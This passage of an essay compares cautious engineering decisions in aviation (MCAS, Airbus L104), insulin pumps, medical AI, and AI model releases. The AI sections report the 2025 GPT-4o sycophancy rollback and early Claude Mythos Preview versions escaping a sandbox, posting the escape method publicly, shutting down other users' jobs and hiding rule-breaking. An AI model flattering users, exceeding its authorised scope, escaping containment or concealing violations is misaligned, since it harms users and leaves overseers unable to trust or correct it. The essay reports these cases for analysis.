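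Simulator training that included an MCAS failure would have addressed the danger more directly. Teal told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made a provisional decision. In 2015 FAA specialists thought that several of the MAX's systems, not including MCAS, would require simulator sessions. The agency eventually required none, and approved a computer course that it estimated pilots could complete in about two hours.

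The goal also affected how Boeing described MCAS. According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function. The employees decided to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim. Most pilots flying the MAX before the Lion Air crash didn't know MCAS existed.

Airlines had good reasons to want short training. As late as January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew the 737. If two pilots shared each two-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, American would have needed about 210 days to train them all once.

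In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It also agreed to cover Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours if the FAA required more than 10 hours or a simulator. Southwest later planned a fleet of nearly 400 MAXs, so the penalty could have approached $400 million. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which would make the penalty about 7% or 8% of the profit per aircraft. Boeing could have absorbed that, but it would probably have been hurt more by losing the argument that the MAX was cheap to adopt, which it was using to sell to every airline that might otherwise buy the rival Airbus A320neo.

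In its reply to the committee's report, Boeing (2020) said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes. It cited a new safety organization, a board committee on safety and a restructuring meant to give engineers a more direct line to top management. It also said the redesigned aircraft had gone through more than 375,000 engineering and test hours and 1,300 test flights, and would be among the most thoroughly scrutinized in history. Boeing didn't address synthetic airspeed or the Southwest contract in the statement. It had already changed its position on training in January 2020, when it recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots after tests that, according to the New York Times, showed pilots using the wrong procedures in emergencies. The FAA then made special training a condition of flying the aircraft again.

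### How a glucose reading becomes a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little leaves glucose high, which mostly does its damage over years, although a severe shortage can also become an emergency. Designers of automatic pumps therefore have a strong reason to err toward giving less.

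An insulin pump supplies a small continuous flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses called boluses, mainly at meals. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose and software adjusts the insulin to keep glucose near a target. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first such system on the market, adjusted the basal flow every five minutes and could stop it up to 30 minutes before glucose was predicted to reach a preset low (*Current Diabetes Technology*). Specialists call this arrangement a hybrid closed loop because the software uses sensor readings to adjust the basal flow automatically, but users still have to enter the carbohydrates in their meals.

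Some simplified arithmetic shows why the limits matter. Take an invented user whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. The sensor reads 200, the target is 120, and half a unit from an earlier dose is still working:

(200 − 120) ÷ 40 − 0.5 = 1.5 units

With a target of 100, the dose would be 2 units. Real algorithms also account for how fast glucose is changing, but a lower target still generally means more insulin.

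If the sensor is wrong and the user's glucose is really 120, the 1.5 units, together with the half unit already working, would lower it to 40, which is dangerously low. A pump that can add no more than 1 unit an hour takes an hour and a half to deliver that dose, and in that time the sensor may recover or the user may notice the error. The limit also means that someone whose glucose really is 200 waits longer for it to come down.

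The 670G's design was cautious in all of these respects. It aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, and users could temporarily raise that target for exercise but couldn't lower it. It corrected high glucose only by adjusting the basal flow, up to a ceiling based on the user's recent insulin needs, and left larger correction doses to the user. After several hours at its maximum or minimum delivery rate, it required a fingerstick blood test and eventually returned to manual mode if the user didn't do one. It also required a fingerstick every 12 hours to calibrate the sensor, which provided an independent check that the original MCAS lacked.

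### What the trials found

Researchers had tested such systems first in laboratories, then with supervised outpatients and finally at home (*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*). The 670G's main trial, by Garg and colleagues (2017), followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months. Adults' share of time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 68.8% to 73.8%, a gain of about 1.2 hours a day, and adolescents' share rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. Time below the range fell in both groups, and nobody had a severe low or ketoacidosis, an emergency that a lack of insulin can cause (*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*).

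On average, the cautious pump performed no worse than the participants' previous treatment. Its limits reduced performance only in comparison with a less restricted pump. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention of being in a study. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports a randomized 12-week trial of a different system, in which participants using automated delivery spent 10.8 percentage points more time in range than the control group, so extra attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

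The absence of severe lows is limited evidence of safety because the 124 participants had only about 31 years of use in total. If the true rate had been one severe low per 10 users per year, a trial of this size would have had about a 5% chance of recording none. With so little data, Medtronic and the FDA had reason to keep the limits tight.

The FDA approved the 670G in September 2016 for people aged 14 and over (*Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*). A later trial covered 105 children aged 7 to 13. Their time in range rose from 56.2% to 65.0%, and they used automatic mode a median of 81% of the time (*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*). The FDA later extended the approval to children aged 7 and over.

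Outside the trials, many people stopped using automatic mode. In *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who had started using it, and 28 of them (30%) stopped within six months. They complained most about calibrations, alarms and the time needed to keep the system working. Those who stopped had worse glucose control to begin with, so they included some of the people who stood to gain most from the system.

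### Were the first limits too strict?

The 780G, Medtronic's successor to the 670G, gives its software more authority. It can deliver correction boluses without the user's confirmation, and users can choose a target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. In its main trial, 157 people used targets of 100 and 120 mg/dL for 45 days each, in random order. Time in range was higher with the 100 mg/dL target. Over the whole study, time below range fell from 2.5% to 1.8% (*Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*).

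The best direct comparison is the FLAIR trial, in which 113 people aged 14 to 29 used both systems, again in random order. They spent 67% of their time in range with the newer system and 63% with the 670G, a difference of almost an hour a day (*Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*). *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that they spent a similar amount of time with low glucose on both systems and that the newer one produced fewer alerts.

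So the 670G's limits look stricter than its users needed, although FLAIR can't show which limit mattered most because Medtronic changed several things at once. Results from ordinary use also suggest this. More than 100,000 users of the 780G in Europe, the Middle East and Africa kept automatic mode on 90% of the time and spent 72.3% of the time with their glucose in range and 2.0% below it (*The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*). Current goals for most people are more than 70% in range and less than 4% below. Users with the lowest glucose target had the best control, but they may also manage their diabetes more carefully in other ways.

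Giving the controls more authority has some drawbacks. Among more than 20,000 US users of Control-IQ, a competing system made by Tandem, more aggressive settings were associated with more time in the target glucose range but also somewhat more time below it. On average, users still spent only 1% of the time below range.

Some patients built their own systems rather than wait for manufacturers to loosen the limits. One of these, Loop, uses open-source software to control a commercial pump. In a study of 558 users, 15 (about 3%) said they had stopped using it within six months, and another 62 stopped sending data without explanation. Even if all 77 had quit, the rate would be 14%, about half the rate among the young people using the 670G. Those who continued had Loop adjusting their insulin at least 83% of the time (*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*).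 People willing to assemble their own medical device are unusually motivated, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an average patient would do with Loop.

The forced returns to manual mode are probably the hardest of the 670G's limits to defend. A dose cap reduces the harm from a bad sensor while leaving the automation on, but a forced exit removes the automation and any protection it was giving. Users who are forced out often enough may not turn it back on. If automatic mode adds five percentage points to time in range and 30% of users abandon it, the average gain falls to 3.5 points. But many of the complaints were about calibrating the sensor, which a higher dose limit wouldn't have fixed.

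### Why gradual increases suited pumps better than aircraft

Boeing raised MCAS's authority in stages. In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed, which the aircraft needed to meet the FAA's stall requirements. Boeing therefore had evidence that a stronger MCAS would do its intended job better. It doesn't seem to have gathered comparable evidence about what a stronger MCAS would do when a sensor failed, though the 2012 simulator result should have prompted it to.

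MCAS rarely activates on a normal flight, so the 17 months of passenger service before the Lion Air crash gave almost no evidence of how crews would cope with a false activation. An insulin pump, by contrast, receives a glucose reading every five minutes. If a new setting is slightly too aggressive, users will spend a little more time with glucose below the target range, and the manufacturer can see this in the data, often before anyone is seriously hurt. Raising a control's authority step by step is sensible when small harms give warning of large ones. For a control like MCAS, the warning has to come from simulating failures with ordinary pilots who don't know what is coming.

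Another difference is that pump users knew automatic mode existed and could switch it off when they found it more trouble than it was worth, which showed Medtronic that something needed to change. By contrast, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

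## Keeping software fixed, or returning to an earlier version

Engineers can check software more thoroughly when it is simple and doesn't change. Some organizations do without a faster processor, or a model that keeps learning, because they can't establish well enough how it would behave. Others install the newer version, find a problem and go back to the old one. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025, and Airbus did it with a flight-control computer that November.

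### How much checking aircraft software needs

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the amount of checking depends on what could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
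| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the program |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has nearly the same number of objectives as Level B but takes considerably more work. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of Level A's objectives, compared with 18 at Level B, and the tests are more demanding. If a program moves a control surface only when four conditions are all true, two tests are enough at Level B, one in which the surface moves and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires testing at least five of the 16 possible combinations, because the developer must also show that each condition can change the result by itself.

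This evidence applies to only one version of the program. After a change, the developer has to work out which results still hold and redo the work behind the rest, so a modest improvement may not be worth the cost of approval. Even meeting 71 objectives doesn't correct a bad specification, which was the main problem with the original MCAS.

### Switching off processor cores

Flight software also has to finish on time. Most modern processors have several cores that can each run their own program, but the cores usually share memory. When two cores need it at once, one has to wait. To get approval, a developer must find the longest time a program could take, which depends on what the other cores are doing.

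Take an invented flight-control program that has to finish within 10 milliseconds. It spends 3 ms calculating and reads memory 40,000 times, at 50 nanoseconds a read. Running alone, it takes:

3 ms + (40,000 × 50 ns) = 3 + 2 = 5 ms

Now put it on a processor with four active cores. In the worst case, every read has to wait for one read from each of the other three cores, so it takes 200 ns:

3 ms + (40,000 × 200 ns) = 3 + 8 = 11 ms

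The developer can't prove that the program will always meet its 10 ms deadline. In practice it might never miss, because the other cores would rarely all access memory at the same moment, and a typical run might take 6 ms. With two of the four cores switched off, a read takes at most 100 ns and the program always finishes within 7 ms, but the aircraft carries twice as much processing power as it uses.

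Real chips are harder to analyze than this because their cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and one core can push out data that another was about to use. Developers can disable the shared cache or divide it among the cores, which slows the average run but makes the longest possible run time easier to calculate. They also have a regulatory reason to leave only one core running, since the special guidance on multicore processors (AMC 20-193 in Europe, AC 20-193 in the US) generally applies only when two or more cores are active.

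Radiation can also make memory unreliable. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a defense against this in the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels, a co-author of DO-178C, worked on in the early 2000s. The developers used extra memory and processing to keep three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

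Airlines could instead use chips that resist radiation, but these are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power, so according to Daniels airliners do without them. Aircraft designers accept the more capable chip in this case because they have another way to deal with its vulnerability to radiation, which is mainly to have several computers check one another.

### Machine learning that stops learning

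A developer can freeze a machine-learning model after training or let it keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only frozen models in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The FAA's AI safety roadmap, published that July, distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. Regulators can approve a learned system one version at a time, much like other software. A learning system may change after approval into a version that nobody has tested, so the checking would have to continue for as long as the system was in use.

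Freezing a model makes it possible to test, but the tests aren't very informative. The program that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single input can exercise nearly every statement in it. A developer could therefore meet the coverage requirement for Level C and learn almost nothing about how the network handles an unusual input, because its behavior depends on millions of numbers set in training. So approval has to depend much more on the training data and on defining the conditions in which the network may operate.

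In aviation, freezing models mainly delays improvements. A developer can still collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Until then, the aircraft flies with a model that may already be worse than one in the laboratory.

### Locked medical algorithms

Medical regulators have a similar preference for fixed software. Early AI devices that the FDA authorized generally used locked algorithms, which give the same output whenever they receive the same input and don't change with use. If a manufacturer wanted to retrain one in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, it normally had to make a new submission.

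A fixed algorithm can become less accurate as the hospital using it changes. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained several models on hospital admissions from one year and tested them on the nine years that followed. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This matters if a hospital treats everyone above a set level of predicted risk.

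Nestor and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, found a much more sudden loss. They trained models on a hospital's older intensive-care records and tested them on later ones. After the hospital changed its record system in 2008, one model's score for predicting deaths dropped by 0.29, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both papers show that a locked algorithm can get worse, but they studied research models, so they don't show how much patients have lost because manufacturers left approved devices unchanged.

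Frequent updating can also be dangerous, because a model's successes can distort the data it learns from and make it worse. Suppose a model warns doctors that a patient is about to deteriorate, the doctors act on the warning, and the patient recovers. In the hospital's records, this looks like a false alarm. A model that retrains itself on those records may learn to stop warning about such patients.

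The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorization again. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in late 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

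For instance, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, and to raise no more false alarms than the version it replaces. A version that found 91% could not be released. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to make the software detect tumors, because that would be a new purpose.

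Caption Health, whose software helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart, was an early user of a change plan. The FDA authorized the software in February 2020 and later drew attention to the company's use of the plan. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many updates manufacturers make under these plans, because manufacturers record the changes in their own files instead of making submissions that would become public.

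A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. It would suit the gradual drift that Davis and colleagues found, since the remedy is to retrain the same model on newer patients. It might not have helped with the new record system, unless the plan had covered such a switch.

### Airbus goes back to L103+

The Airbus A320 family has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Normally the flight-control system stops pilots from pulling the nose up too far or flying too slowly. After certain failures, it switches to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks some of these protections.

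Software version L104 restored some of what was missing, according to Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024). It limited how far the nose could rise in alternate law while the flaps were retracted. It also kept the normal protections, in a weaker form, if both systems that damp side-to-side swinging failed. Several smaller changes dealt with other problems, such as the loss of both ailerons at takeoff.

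Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes two limits on how steeply the nose could pitch up. One was the steepest angle a pilot could reach by holding the stick back, and the other was the steepest angle the aircraft would hold once the pilot let go. Both varied with altitude. The more capable version of the software was itself a safety measure, because these limits were meant to delay a stall if a confused pilot kept pulling back. Airbus gave the software to airlines for free to encourage them to install it.

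On October 30, 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped while the aircraft was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

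JetBlue's technical staff used the flight recorder to trace the fault to one of the two ELACs and replaced it (AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes their report). Airbus investigated further and concluded that the same fault could occur on other aircraft, so replacing that one computer was not enough.

On November 28, Airbus told airlines to remove L104 from the affected aircraft before their next flight. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) says the investigation found a vulnerability to solar flares in ELACs running L104, while earlier versions for the same computer were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. EASA made the instruction compulsory the same day in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which allowed an aircraft up to three flights without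 passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

Airbus and EASA acted on one known event and a technical analysis, and could hardly have waited for better statistics. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. If each flew five times a day, they made about 870,000 flights in the 29 days between the incident and the alert. A fault that appears once in that many flights would have had roughly a 1 in 900 chance of appearing in 1,000 test flights. Yet one occurrence in 870,000 flights is still far more than regulators' targets allow for a failure that could destroy an aircraft.

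The alert came on the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans travel. In a press statement, Airbus (2025) apologized and acknowledged that the work would disrupt flights. *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (Broderick, 2025) reported that the directive covered about 60% of the A320 family aircraft then in service. But Airbus told FLYER that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work by December 1 (*Solar flares trigger software glitch on Airbus A320*, 2025).

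Mechanics could finish so quickly because most of the aircraft only needed L103+, the version before L104, loaded onto their existing computers. Industry sources quoted in CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* put this group at about two-thirds. Where mechanics couldn't load software on board, they had to replace both ELACs with units that already had L103+. Airbus estimated three hours of labor per aircraft, which the FAA priced at $255 in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). For 6,000 aircraft, that labor comes to about $1.5 million, although cancelled flights and replacement computers must have cost much more.

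The loss in safety was probably small. Across all models, Airbus aircraft have on average one significant upset every two years, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), and none has had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the past ten years. EASA's first directive permitted only L103+ on the affected aircraft and stood for a little over seven months. About 0.3 significant upsets would be expected in that time, and L104 would have helped in only some upsets. But the fault had already injured 22 people and might break up an aircraft. Returning to L103+ looks like the right decision even if the analysis overstated the danger several times over.

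The alert covered A320s with newer engines, and older ones that had upturned wingtips called sharklets or used a function that reduces loads on the wing. Other older aircraft could keep L104, which would make sense if they had more structural strength to spare, though Airbus didn't give that reason.

The cause of the computer's malfunction is still uncertain. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, says solar radiation was elevated at the time. But when EASA replaced its emergency order in July 2026, it still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's wording is similarly cautious. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function which the other computing channels didn't cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data, but he makes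 clear that this is a guess. According to a mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it wasn't responsible for the software behind the function in question.

If Daniels is right, L104 counts against trusting a long list of objectives. Software that moves an airliner's elevators normally has to meet Level A, and guidance on radiation had existed for years. L103+ had gone through the same kind of approval, but it had also flown in large numbers of aircraft without this fault being discovered. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the July replacement, keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later versions that Airbus approves, which gives Airbus a way to restore the lost protections.

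### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, including one released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a safety problem as well as an irritation, because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

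The cause seems to be the way OpenAI combined several changes. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A simplified example with invented scores shows what this can do. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, honesty wins:

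- honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77
- flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If they count for 40%, flattery wins:

- honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. In some conversations, ChatGPT's memory of the user also made the problem worse.

Most of the test results supported a launch. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the training, because both relied heavily on what users liked in the moment. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required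 for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". A few said this model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, the company wrote "we decided" without naming the person or committee responsible.

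The decision looks worse now than it may have looked then. The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about half of all new models, holding back each one would have slowed releases considerably. But a short delay would have done little harm here, because users already had a working version, and the company could have used the time to ask the testers what bothered them.

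By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. No regulator is known to have ordered this, but the size of ChatGPT's audience put pressure on the company. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

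By returning to the earlier version, OpenAI lost whatever was good about the update, including more recent data and better use of memory. It also gave up a model that users in the A/B test had seemed to prefer, which is unusual for a company. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first public explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the later, longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

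OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. Behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates, after releasing this one without much notice. OpenAI set these commitments itself and would still decide whether a tester's doubts were serious enough to stop a release.

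### What made the rollbacks possible

Airbus and OpenAI each had an earlier version that worked, a quick way to install it, and good reason to think the update had caused the problem. Boeing had no working earlier version to return to in 2019, because the 737 MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling rules. The aircraft stayed on the ground while engineers designed a new version of the software.

Neither company had to understand the fault completely before returning to an earlier version. Airbus only needed to know that L104 was vulnerable and L103+ wasn't, which is much easier to establish than how a particle of radiation moved an elevator. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o first and continued its investigation afterwards. Reverting therefore has a large advantage over a repair, which can fail if engineers have misunderstood the cause, as Waymo found when its first measures for freeway construction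 zones didn't work.

An old version is only useful if people can still run it. Airbus needed spare ELACs for the aircraft that couldn't load software on board. OpenAI could go back to an earlier version more easily because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. A developer that lets people download a model can offer them an earlier version, but it can't make them use it.

Old versions also go out of date. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the version it restored was probably only a few months old. But a hospital that has changed its record system might find that a model from before the change performs worse than the faulty model it replaces.

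If OpenAI had released the April changes one at a time, it might have been able to withdraw the new feedback signal and keep the fresher data, rather than roll back both. But each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company suspects the trouble came from combining them. Releasing them in sequence would have helped only if someone had retested the whole model after each step, with a test that could detect flattery.

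## Withholding or delaying a more capable AI model

Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo what people have already done with the newer one. If a model could help someone break into a hospital's network, even a few days of public access may be too many. Some developers have therefore held models back from public release. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and, for a few weeks, Astra in 2026. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

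### From test results to a release decision

A developer first measures what the model can do. To test hacking ability, for example, it gives the model practice challenges, then lets the model look for flaws in real software, and compares the results with the previous model's. For some dangers, testers also use a copy without safety training, because otherwise they can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing.

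The developer then judges how the model could cause harm. People could misuse it, for example by getting its help with an attack. The model could also misbehave by doing something nobody authorized, such as breaking out of a test environment to finish a task. Withholding the model from the public only prevents misuse. A misbehaving model can do damage inside the company that is training it, so the company may also have to restrict its own staff's access or stop the training.

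A developer can keep a more capable model to itself, offer it only to selected users (a limited release), or delay its release while engineers work on safeguards. It also needs to decide what would justify opening access, such as a safeguard that passes certain tests. The developer cannot reverse open access if people can download the model.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. The company said it wouldn't publish the full model because it was worried about malicious uses (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Instead, it published a version 8% of the size, followed by one about a quarter of the full size, one about half the size in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the time between releases let OpenAI study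 risks and benefits as the models grew.

By November, OpenAI had some evidence that releasing the full GPT-2 model would add little danger. People gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that anyone could already download. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Others had released larger language models by then.

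Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was very useful, because other researchers could easily replicate the work. She thought it might still set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

OpenAI later changed its view. After about two years of offering newer models to outside developers, it concluded that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 decision as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power". By then, the company preferred to release increasingly capable systems one after another and learn from how people used each one.

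Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, argued that the company had released GPT-2 in steps while sharing what it learned (Fortune, 2025). He seems right about the method, but it is harder to say whether the danger justified spreading the release over nine months, since the lack of known misuse could mean that the caution worked or that it was never needed.

### A day of testing before Anthropic's staff got Mythos

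Before Anthropic had to decide whether to release Mythos Preview, early training results suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and the company feared it might damage internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a precaution new to the company, a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a version looked ready.

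During that day, only a small group had access. Specialists in security, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of tests. They gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff and watched what it did. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that define a model, and it refused. The team found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got the model on February 24.

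The review missed the worst behavior. Anthropic went on to record a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a tester told one early version to escape from a sealed-off computer, it did, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another to stop one job on a shared server, it shut down everyone's similar jobs. Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

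A one-day review is unlikely to catch rare behavior. Anthropic says early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. If that happens once in 100,000 interactions, a team that checks 10,000 a day has about a 10% chance of seeing it on the first day, and a second day would only raise the chance to 18%. More realistic tests would probably help more than extra time. Anthropic's automated tests had trouble imitating very long work sessions, and a small group of testers couldn't try the model in as many settings as the whole staff later did.

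OpenAI had a similar experience. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported in July 2026 that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways its tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then let some staff use the model again. Anthropic still considers its 24-hour review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, which is reasonable because the check takes only a day.

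### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic based its release decision mainly on the risk of misuse. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. The gap was much wider when the models had to turn web browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

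Those numbers probably exaggerate the range of the model's skill. In the formal version of the browser test, which left out some of the browser's defenses, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Outside testers found it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. But the network had no active defenses, and the model failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial systems.

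On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the company wanted defenders to have time to fix their software before attackers got a similar model.

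The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests with classifiers, separate automated systems that label a request or answer as harmless or possibly harmful. Because it had already vetted the partners, it chose not to block anything the classifiers flagged, but it planned to block many of the same requests in models for general release.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It had assessed Mythos Preview under the policy for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It dealt with hacking separately. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, but no government is known to have ordered the restriction. The company was therefore more cautious than its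 policy required, and it could have dropped the restriction at any time without breaking the policy.

Anthropic made wider access conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try first on a less capable model. By June 2, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it was adding about 150 organizations. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release.

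One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with Mythos-level abilities that routes risky requests to a less capable one. The company seems to have made its safeguards strong before it could make them precise, since its head of product management told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work might also go to the weaker model (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use versions with fewer restrictions. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

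Huyen's objection to the GPT-2 release applies here too, because defenders benefit only until someone else builds a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI had a model it considered critically dangerous, although it restricted that one as well. A few months is a short time to repair the world's software, but long enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used programs.

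### OpenAI slows down Astra

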